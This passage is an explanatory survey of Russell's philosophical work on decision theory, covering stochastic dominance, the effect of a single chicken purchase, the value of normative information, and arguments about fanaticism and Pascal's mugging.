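They give little weight, though, to the bare intuition that it's silly to pay a lot for a tiny chance of a huge prize, because people have poor intuitions about large numbers. In one experiment, people asked about saving 20,000 birds were willing to pay no more than people asked about saving 2,000.

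### Infinite values that cause no trouble

Bounded utility satisfies the Countable Sure Thing Principle, but so do other kinds of preference. Suppose Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home, and would take any chance of the aquarium, however small, over a guaranteed trip to the park. No ordinary number is high enough to be the aquarium's utility. If home is worth 0, the park 1 and the aquarium a million, a one-in-two-million chance of the aquarium is worth only a half.

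We can instead describe her preferences by giving each prospect two numbers, the probability of the aquarium followed by the probability of the park. Maggie compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. A 1 per cent chance of the aquarium gives (0.01, 0), which beats a certain trip to the park, (0, 1). The aquarium is infinitely better than the park for her, yet she never has the kind of problem Lin has.

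Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves a theorem about anyone who can rank all prospects in a consistent order. (Preferences are "Archimedean" if nothing is infinitely better than anything else.) Their preferences satisfy a version of the principle stated in terms of probabilities if and only if they can be represented as follows. Each outcome has a sequence of numbers between −1 and 1, and the person prefers the prospect with the higher expected value for the first number. If the prospects tie, the second number is compared in the same way, and so on. Some preferences need infinitely long sequences. Bounded utility is the special case where one number is enough.

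Because every sequence has a first place, the theorem rules out an endless series of kinds of value, each infinitely more important than the last, but it allows an endless series in which each is infinitely less important than the last. For example, you may care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on forever, but you may not care infinitely more about each day's happiness than about the previous day's. If you did, a gamble with some chance of a reward on each of those days would be better than every reward it could give you, which would make it an improper prospect. Russell and Isaacs don't find this asymmetry intuitive, and say only that "This strange place is where the argument leads."

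The theorem also separates two problems about infinity that are easy to confuse. People who follow the principle are safe from the St. Petersburg gamble but not from Pascal's wager, in which the slightest chance of heaven outweighs every earthly good. Maggie is in this position with the aquarium.

### Stochastic Dominance and its repair

Lin could have used Stochastic Dominance to see, without calculating anything, that B with an extra $50 was better than A. Under this principle, one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes this as a general theory of choice. He argues that, given enough background uncertainty, it yields most of the plausible advice of expected utility theory and avoids most of its paradoxes.

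In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell accepts the idea behind stochastic dominance but argues that the usual definition is wrong. The idea combines the thought that a prospect is at least as good as another if it is sure to turn out at least as well with the thought that only the probabilities of outcomes matter. Suppose you can win a scooter by betting that a card will be red or by betting that it will be a club. Betting on red isn't sure to do at least as well as betting on clubs, because the card might be a club. But it is sure to do at least as well as betting on diamonds, which is exactly as good as betting on clubs because the two suits are equally likely. So betting on red is at least as good as betting on clubs.

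To apply the usual definition of stochastic dominance, you compare, for each possible outcome, how likely each prospect is to produce something at least that good. This works if ordinary numbers can represent the values of the outcomes. It can fail when two outcomes are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. For example, suppose Inga is choosing between two cafés. She wants good coffee and a calm place to write, and regards these as incommensurable.

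| Outcome | Percolator | Quixote's |
|---|---|---|
| Good coffee and calm | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Good coffee only | 0 | 1/3 |
| Calm only | 0 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/3 | 0 |

The Percolator has the better chance of providing both coffee and calm. The cafés have the same chance, 2/3, of providing something at least as good as coffee alone, and the same chance of providing something at least as good as calm alone. So the Percolator dominates on the usual definition. But whenever it doesn't provide coffee and calm, the owner has closed for the day, and Inga loses most of her writing time. If that is bad enough, she should clearly go to Quixote's.

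On Russell's repaired definition, one prospect stochastically dominates another if you can pair their outcomes, without changing any probabilities, so that the first prospect's outcome is at least as good in every pair. The Percolator does not dominate Quixote's because its 1/3 chance of "neither" must be paired with some outcome at Quixote's, and every outcome there is better than "neither".

Russell also considers a simpler repair, letting a threshold be a set of outcomes, such as "coffee or calm or both". The Percolator reaches this threshold with probability 2/3, and Quixote's reaches it with certainty. But this repair goes wrong in some infinite cases. Suppose Lexy cares infinitely more about love than about money, and the amount of love in her life is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, whatever she does. She sees a $100 bill on the ground. The money could matter only as a tie-breaker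 between exactly equal amounts of love, and any exact amount has probability zero. She is therefore just as likely to reach every threshold if she leaves the bill, so by this test leaving it is at least as good as taking it. The pairing test avoids this result.

The mistake affects Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), which defines the principle outcome by outcome, so Inga's choice is a counterexample to the principle as stated. They apply it to a puzzle in which you can't rank being a lawyer against being a poet, even with a dollar added to either salary. The first gamble makes you a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The second swaps the careers and adds a dollar either way. However the coin lands, you won't prefer what the second gamble gives you, but Francis and Gustafsson argue that you should still prefer the second gamble. They need a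 better definition, but their conclusion about this case also follows from Russell's version, since you can pair each career in the first gamble with the same career plus a dollar in the second.

### Does buying one chicken matter?

Small chances of large effects also arise in everyday purchases. Many philosophers think the world would be better if nobody bought factory-farmed chicken, but that one person's purchases make no difference. Their argument, known as the inefficacy objection, is that supply chains are so long and wasteful that a farm will almost certainly raise the same number of birds whatever one person buys.

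The standard reply, from Shelly Kagan and others, is that if farms adjust production in batches of n birds, you have about a 1/n chance of triggering a batch, so you should expect to add about one bird. In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) agree with the critics that this doesn't follow. One of those critics, Mark Budolfson, imagines a T-shirt maker who always prints 20,000 shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 only if sales passed 18,000. If you buy one shirt, your chance of triggering the extra 5,000 is far below 1/5,000.

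The first of the two steps in their own argument is that buying *many* chickens makes a proportionate difference. They cite an estimate by Bailey Norwood, Jayson Lusk and colleagues that production rises by 0.76 chickens for each extra chicken that people want to buy, so if Americans wanted a million more, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The figure is below one because extra demand raises the price, which puts off some other buyers. They also give US figures for broiler eggs hatched, which rose by 16 per cent, from 8.32 billion in 1997 to 9.62 billion in 2017. Total chicken consumption rose by about half over the same period, as the population grew by 19 per cent and consumption per person by 28 per cent, but producers were also getting more meat from each bird. These figures are much weaker evidence than the 0.76 estimate.

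The second step goes from the effect of buying many chickens to the effect of buying one, and Isaacs and colleagues give two arguments for it. If a million purchases together add 760,000 birds, the average purchase adds 0.76. Yours could add far less only if others added more. But a million chickens spread across the country in a week comes to fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells more than a thousand. It would be strange if such a small change made the next purchase add far more birds than yours.

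The other argument allows production to respond in sudden jumps. You don't know exactly how many chickens other people will buy, so you don't know how close you are to a jump. Suppose your best guess for the year is 9.6 billion, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Then there is at most about a 4 per cent chance that the total falls in any given range of a million. If an extra million purchases would add 760,000 birds on average, and could never add more than two million, your single purchase adds at least

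0.76 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.68

chickens in expectation. The T-shirt case escapes this argument because you know a great deal about the maker's sales. Nobody knows the national demand for chicken so precisely.

The critics also say that each link in the supply chain may fail to pass on the effect of your purchase. Suppose shops send their orders by carrier pigeon and wholesalers send theirs by skywriting, each with a 10 per cent chance of getting through. Only 1 per cent of the effect of one purchase would reach the farm, but the same would be true of a million purchases. Since large changes in demand do reach farms, the loss can't be that great. Isaacs and colleagues accept that your purchase will probably have no effect. But occasionally it might help to keep a struggling farm open for another day, which can mean another day of suffering for 40,000 birds.

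So if a chicken's suffering is much worse than giving up its meat, buying a chicken is wrong. The exact figure of 0.76 hardly matters. Cutting it to 0.25 would be like reducing a chicken's time on the farm from 40 days to 10, and the meal still wouldn't be worth it. The argument's weakest assumption is that 0.76 holds for a change as small as a million chickens, about half a per cent of a week's consumption. The argument also assumes that a 1 per cent chance of harming 100 birds is as bad as harming one for certain, which is much easier to accept with stakes this modest than in the St. Petersburg game.

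### Is it useful to learn moral truths?

In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) asks whether learning what you ought to do is useful in the way that learning ordinary facts is. For example, if you don't know how bad animal suffering is, it seems useful to find out before you go shopping. Most of his examples are about whether it is rational to avoid risk, but he means his conclusions to apply to moral questions too.

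Rita can gamble on a coin toss, with utility 96 for heads and 0 for tails, or pass and get 32. Under expected utility theory, the gamble is worth 48, so she should take it. Under a risk-averse theory like Buchak's, which here squares the 1/2 chance of winning, it is worth 1/4 × 96 = 24, so she should pass. Rita thinks each theory is equally likely to be correct. An oracle offers to tell her which one is correct, and she will then follow that theory.

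| Option | Expected utility | Risk-averse theory |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 |

Asking is worse than gambling according to both theories, so if either is right, Rita should refuse to learn which one. Averaging the columns puts asking last, with 31.

Russell makes asking worthwhile by using each theory only for the cases in which it is correct. If expected utility theory is correct, asking leads Rita to gamble, which is worth 48. If the risk-averse theory is correct, asking leads her to pass, which is worth 32. Asking is therefore worth 40 on average, compared with 36 for gambling without asking and 32 for passing without asking. Russell proves that anyone who always values normative information must combine theories in this general way, giving at least a little weight to every theory that might be true.

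But the same approach can also give someone reason to avoid learning an ordinary fact. Rico, who is also unsure which theory is correct, can either take a gamble or pass and receive 23 for certain. The gamble pays 23 if expected utility theory is correct. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the payoff depends on two coins: 96 for two heads, 0 for heads then tails, and 32 if the first coin lands tails. The risk-averse theory values this gamble at 22, so he should pass. If he can see the first coin before deciding, though, that theory will value the gamble at 24 after heads and 32 after tails. He will gamble either way if he looks, so he does better to pass without looking and take the certain 23.

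Rico faces the same problem as Lin, but his case needs only a two-sided coin. As long as risk aversion might be rational, you can't always value both normative and empirical information. You might conclude that learning what you ought to do isn't always useful, or that it matters more than learning facts. You might also decide that each principle weakens the case for the other, and that it is sometimes rational to avoid information. Russell says he doesn't know which is right.

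## Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023) begins with Kayla, who has a slight cough. It is probably an allergy, but it might be COVID-19, and her grandfather will be at her mother's birthday party. She stays at home, which upsets her mother and probably protects nobody. Russell thinks a sacrifice like this can be right when the stakes are high enough, and asks whether it can still be right when trillions of lives are at stake but the chance of doing any good is minuscule.

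Fanaticism is the thesis that for any finite good x and any non-zero probability p, some finite good y is so large that a chance p of y is better than x for sure. Negative Fanaticism is the matching thesis that a sure loss is better than a tiny risk of a sufficiently enormous one.

Whether this is true matters in practice to longtermists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one part in a million million million million would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. Russell's own example is closer to a real choice for donors, who could either prevent thousands of cases of malaria or very slightly reduce the risk of an extreme catastrophe from climate change, artificial intelligence or pandemics.

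Bostrom's reasoning assumes that value grows in proportion to the number of happy people, and that we should maximize expected value. You can reject his conclusion by denying either assumption. Russell examines two arguments for Fanaticism that don't rely on either.

### Distant galaxies

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that anyone who rejects Fanaticism must let their choices here depend on remote events. Suppose for now that only the number of happy lives matters. X and Y are prospects for our part of the universe, and B is what may be happening in a distant galaxy that we can't affect.

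| | 99% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 0 |
| X with B | 1,001,000 | 0 |
| Y with B | 1,000 | 1,000 |

One premise is that a much higher chance of many more happy lives is better than a much lower chance of fewer. X is therefore better than Y, which is hard to dispute. The other premise is Separability, the principle that whether one prospect is better than another does not depend on what happens in distant parts of the world that the choice cannot affect. So X with B is better than Y with B, which means that a 99 per cent chance of 1,001,000 lives is better than 1,000 lives for certain.

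By the same reasoning, a 98 per cent chance of saving some larger number is better than the 99 per cent chance, and so on. After 90 trades, you have only a 10 per cent chance of saving an enormous number of lives. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, that gamble is better than saving the 1,000 lives you began with. With smaller steps, the chance can be made as small as you like.

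Each trade looks good even without the galaxy, but the final result looks terrible, so intuitions about the individual trades don't settle whether to accept them all. The galaxy gives a further reason not to refuse any of them.

### Two copies of the same lottery

Russell accepts that the conclusion follows but argues that Separability is false if the number of lives is all that matters. He adapts a proof by the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, which Zach Goodsell had already applied to populations.

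Let W be a St. Petersburg gamble that pays in happy lives instead of dollars (2, 4, 8 and so on). X and Y each pay one fewer life at the same probabilities (1, 3, 7 and so on). Stochastic Dominance implies that W is better than both X and Y. If one lottery is here and another is in a distant galaxy, Separability implies that two copies of W are better than X with W, which is better than X with Y.

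The probabilities don't determine which payoffs occur together, so Russell uses a bonus coin to pair them. X yields 1 life if the bonus coin lands heads, and one less than twice what W yields if it lands tails. Y does the reverse. The columns below show the flip on which the main coin first lands heads.

| | Bonus heads: 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Bonus tails: 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
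| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X and Y each still have a 1/2 chance of paying 1, a 1/4 chance of paying 3 and a 1/8 chance of paying 7. But together they pay the same as two copies of W, whatever happens. Two copies of W therefore can't be better than X and Y together, so Separability and Stochastic Dominance can't both be true.

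You could give up Stochastic Dominance instead. Seidenfeld and colleagues concluded that two prospects can differ in value even if they give every outcome the same probability. Here, though, you would have to believe it matters morally which fair coins somebody tosses. You could also deny that a prospect is better if it is sure to turn out better. Russell writes that "if dominance reasoning is wrong, then I don't want to be right", and he can't see what the point of comparing prospects would be without it.

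A more promising response is to deny that only the number of lives matters. The proof relies on a weaker assumption, which Russell calls Compensation. It says that adding enough good things far away can always make up for losing something good nearby, and vice versa. Compensation fails if each galaxy has a limited capacity for value. Suppose total utility is the sum of utility here and utility in the distant galaxy, each capped at 1. If the distant galaxy is already at 0.99, no improvement there can make up for losing 0.5 here. Separability is then true, but Fanaticism is false because no outcome can be worth more than 2.

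Russell shows that, given Stochastic Dominance and two modest assumptions about outcomes, Separability rules out Fanaticism. If Fanaticism were true, then for any combination of good things here and far away, there would be a better fifty-fifty gamble on an even greater combination. Under Separability, you could move the distant part of the prize from heads to tails without making the gamble worse. Heads would then win you something only here, and tails something only far away, and a large enough good here would be at least as good as either prize. So something here could always make up for what is lost elsewhere, which is enough for the W, X and Y proof to produce a contradiction. Russell announced this result in the working paper and gave the proof in the published version.

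Beckstead and Thomas had anticipated some of this, writing that modest violations of Separability might be acceptable, but not the dramatic ones that come with rejecting Fanaticism. Their argument needs Separability only for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, and this restricted principle is consistent with Stochastic Dominance. But Russell questions why anyone would believe the restricted principle. The natural reason, that events we can't affect are irrelevant, supports the unrestricted principle just as well.

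### What happened in the Indus Valley

Wilkinson admits in *In defence of fanaticism* that his own intuition is against Fanaticism, but he thinks such intuitions are unreliable. For example, jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance.

His favourite argument develops an old objection to judging populations by their average happiness. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because they affect the average. This seems absurd. The objection relies on Background Independence, the principle that adding a fixed, known set of distant events never changes which of two prospects is better. Because the background involves no uncertainty, the W, X and Y proof doesn't refute this principle.

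Suppose Fanaticism is false, and that a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives is no better than saving ten for certain. We know little about how much happiness and misery there was in the ancient Indus Valley, so the world's total is very uncertain whichever option you choose. Saving ten lives raises the total to a given level only if this background falls short of that level by ten lives or fewer. The gamble raises the total to that level if it pays off and the background falls short by a million or fewer. If your uncertainty is wide enough, the gamble is more likely than the safe option to reach any given level, so it stochastically dominates the safe option once you include the Indus Valley. Christian Tarsney had proved the general result.

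Archaeologists could remove the uncertainty, but whatever they found, Background Independence would imply that the gamble was no better than the safe option. So you should now prefer the gamble, even though you know you wouldn't if you learned more. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than Fanaticism.

Russell identifies the principle at work as Negative Reflection: if X is not better than Y given any possible answer to a question, then X is not better than Y now. He proves that Negative Reflection and Stochastic Dominance together rule out Fanaticism. If Fanaticism is true, you can construct an improper prospect by choosing prizes that grow fast enough. Two independent gambles of this kind recreate the problem of Lin's two tickets. The gamble with slightly larger prizes is better by Stochastic Dominance, but it is not better given any particular amount it might pay. Wilkinson's premises are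 therefore inconsistent.

They also conflict with the common view that some good things are incomparable, like the careers of lawyer and poet in Francis and Gustafsson's puzzle. By Stochastic Dominance, the gamble with the extra dollar is better, but it isn't better given heads or given tails. Russell would rather give up incomparability. But he points out that even people who accept incomparability can use a similar principle about being "at least as good", which also rules out Fanaticism.

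### Weaker principles

The obvious repair, using Savage's Sure Thing Principle, fails because the principle covers only questions with finitely many answers, and Wilkinson's construction needs infinitely many possible backgrounds. Russell instead gives a new argument, combining the principle with Background Independence, Compensation for gains and losses, and two technical assumptions to prove that either Fanaticism or Negative Fanaticism must be true.

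In a simple model, the utility of n happy lives is −2^(−n), so no lives have utility −1, one life −1/2 and two lives −1/4. Utility can never rise above 0, so Fanaticism is false. One life for certain is better than an even chance of none or two, because −0.5 is greater than the average of −1 and −0.25. Background Independence requires the same caution when every outcome is worse by a fixed amount, so the formula must also hold for unhappy lives, counted as negative values of n. Ten unhappy lives then have utility −1,024, and thirty have about −1.07 billion. A one-in-a-million risk of thirty unhappy lives is therefore worse than ten unhappy lives for certain.

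So the weak principles support some form of Fanaticism, and the strong ones rule it out. Russell thinks it is unprincipled to accept only the weak ones, because the reasons for accepting the two sets are so similar.

Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, accepts that Russell's proofs are correct but thinks he can meet this challenge. He proposes that Separability holds when the background is probabilistically *independent* of your options, meaning that learning how one turns out gives you no information about the other. This blocks the W, X and Y proof, because all three lotteries depend on the same coins. But the Indus Valley argument still works, because what happened there is independent of what you do today. Together with Stochastic Dominance, Wilkinson's principle implies a much stronger claim than Fanaticism, that a prospect is better than another whenever it has a higher expected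 value.

He also agrees with Russell that Separability for finitely many outcomes is poorly motivated, and adds that the principle wouldn't help much in practice, because your choice today could still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St. Petersburg game.

Wilkinson considers several reasons for accepting his own principle and rejects two of them. People might care about hedging their bets, but his principle leaves almost no room for such caution. The infinite version of the Sure Thing Principle would also support it, but is inconsistent with Fanaticism. He therefore weakens that version to cover only cases where, whatever you learn, you will face the same pair of options, with every outcome better or worse by the same fixed amount. In those cases, if you would prefer the same option whatever you learned, you should prefer it now. With the two St. Petersburg gambles, the pair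 of options you face depends on what you learn, so the weaker principle doesn't apply.

This answers Russell, since it gives a reason to accept the restricted principle that isn't also a reason to accept the unrestricted one. But it assumes that shifting the value of every outcome by the same amount doesn't change which option is better. Anyone who avoids Fanaticism by giving up Background Independence already denies that.

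### Russell's verdict

Russell ends up with several consistent views. He takes Stochastic Dominance for granted in all of them.

| View | What you can keep | What you must give up |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility, with separate ceilings for near and far | Negative Reflection, Separability | Compensation, Fanaticism |
| Bounded utility, with one ceiling for the total | Negative Reflection, Compensation | Separability, Background Independence, Fanaticism |
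| Stochastic Dominance as the only rule of choice | Sure Thing Principle, Background Independence, Compensation | Separability, many comparisons between prospects, Fanaticism |
| Expected number of happy lives | Sure Thing Principle, Background Independence, Compensation, Fanaticism | Separability, Negative Reflection |

You could also reject the Sure Thing Principle by ignoring very small probabilities or giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Information could then be harmful even in simple cases, and whether Fanaticism is true would remain an open question.

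Russell argues that maximizing the expected number of happy lives loses its advantage in elegance once there are infinitely many possibilities. Its defenders could accept some odd verdicts because their principles were so simple and general, but in infinite cases they have to restrict those principles, while their opponents can keep some of the general versions. He thinks we can't dismiss such cases as brainteasers, since there really are infinitely many ways our universe might be.

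Still, he doesn't conclude that Fanaticism is false. He writes of the surviving views, "I don't know which is true (if any)". In the abstract of the working paper, *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021), he said that neither argument was persuasive. He dropped this from the published abstract, but in the body of both versions he says that neither persuades him. He also simplified the definition of Stochastic Dominance in the published version, in line with the repair he makes in "Fixing Stochastic Dominance".

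Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defends the thesis for rescues without relying on distant events. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. You are sure to reach the small island if you head there, but have only a 1/3 chance of reaching the large one. You don't know who is where, and each of the five is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Heading there gives everyone a 1/5 chance of survival, while heading for the large island gives everyone a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance. Heading for the large island is therefore better for everyone, and learning who is where shouldn't change your choice. The argument works for any chance of reaching the large island, however small, if enough people live there.

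This is a problem for anyone who puts a ceiling on the value of saving lives, because they must sometimes prefer a rescue that gives every person a lower chance of survival. But Kowalczyk's principles also contradict each other when infinitely many people might exist, so Russell's worry about restricting principles applies to him too. Kowalczyk replies that "better" may have no single correct meaning in infinite cases. Galileo noticed a similar problem with "more", since there seem to be fewer square numbers than whole numbers, yet you can pair them off one to one. If Fanaticism is true on every acceptable meaning of "better", we don't need to choose between them. But Kowalczyk counts a meaning as acceptable only if it preserves his principles in finite cases, and Russell's worry is that the infinite cases should make us less confident of the principles even there.

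### Slightly better odds

You can reject Fanaticism without having to always take the safe option. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) distinguishes Fanaticism from the opposite requirement, that you must sometimes prefer a sure good to a tiny chance of a greater good, however large. He argues that we may be under neither requirement, because some prospects may be incomparable.

Tarsney also points out that real choices are rarely between a tiny chance of success and certain failure. Your candidate might have about an even chance of winning, and your vote makes victory very slightly more likely. Similarly, humanity might or might not survive whatever you do, and a donation slightly changes the odds. He argues that people with anti-fanatical intuitions should want to resist making sacrifices for these small shifts too. But he proves that they can't do so in general if they accept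 that preferences shouldn't be circular, that a minimal dominance principle is true, and that any outcome could be better or worse.

Even bounding utility doesn't always stop tiny chances of vast outcomes from deciding a choice. If the possible futures are already close to the upper or lower bound, a sure improvement to each adds almost no utility. A tiny shift in probability from a terrible future to a wonderful one can easily add more. So a donor who rejects Fanaticism might still have to choose preventing catastrophe over preventing malaria.

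### Pascal and the muggers

The chances in such cases are also hard to estimate. Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who tells you that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, or 1.25 lives in expectation. If the probability could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion either way, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25.

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, asks whether allowing for such mistakes would protect us from fanatical choices. The manuscript, a dialogue, continues a story by Bostrom. Pascal has just given his wallet to a man who claimed magical powers and promised him 10^18 days of happy life in return. Pascal put the chance that the man was honest at 10^−16. He assigns one unit of utility, or "util", to the wallet and one to each happy day, so he thinks he gave up 1 util for an expected 100. His friend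 Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers asks its victims for their probabilities and then promises enough to make the deal look good.

They decide to plan for the next mugger, much as Isaacs and Russell plan for mistakes in "Updating Without Evidence". In their simple model, half the muggers have a "High" chance of being honest, 10^−16, and the rest have a "Low" one, 10^−20. Pascal can't tell them apart at all, so his guess is no better than a coin toss. Whatever he guesses, the average chance that the mugger is honest is

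1/2 × 10^−16 + 1/2 × 10^−20 ≈ 5 × 10^−17.

Each mugger offers just enough happy days to make the wallet seem to earn a 50 per cent return.

| Pascal's guess | Days offered | Expected value when planning | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.5 × 10^16 | about 0.75 utils | 1 util |
| Low | 1.5 × 10^20 | about 7,500 utils | 1 util |

So Pascal should plan to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem especially dishonest. This is bizarre, but there is a reason for it. If his estimate of the chance that a mugger is honest is surprisingly low, it is probably too low, and the mugger has offered far more days to make up for it.

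Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and stick to the average. Arnauld agrees that the model is too simple here, since real people can judge honesty a little. More seriously, planning protects Pascal only from muggers who promise small returns. Halving the value of a "High" offer leads him to refuse a promised return of 1.5 utils, but not one of 100. Allowing for mistakes changes how large a promise must be to persuade him, but some promises are still large enough.

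Arnauld thinks the exercise may be more useful to honest donors. He imagines people in the 21st century who could buy nets to protect children from deadly fevers, or pay for "magical machines" that would help far more people if they worked. The machines are probably a joking reference to AI. Nobody is trying to cheat these donors, who are estimating the chances as well as they can. If they expect to overestimate small chances, they should plan to scale down the expected benefits they calculate. Pascal reminds him that when an estimate comes out surprisingly low, they should scale it up.
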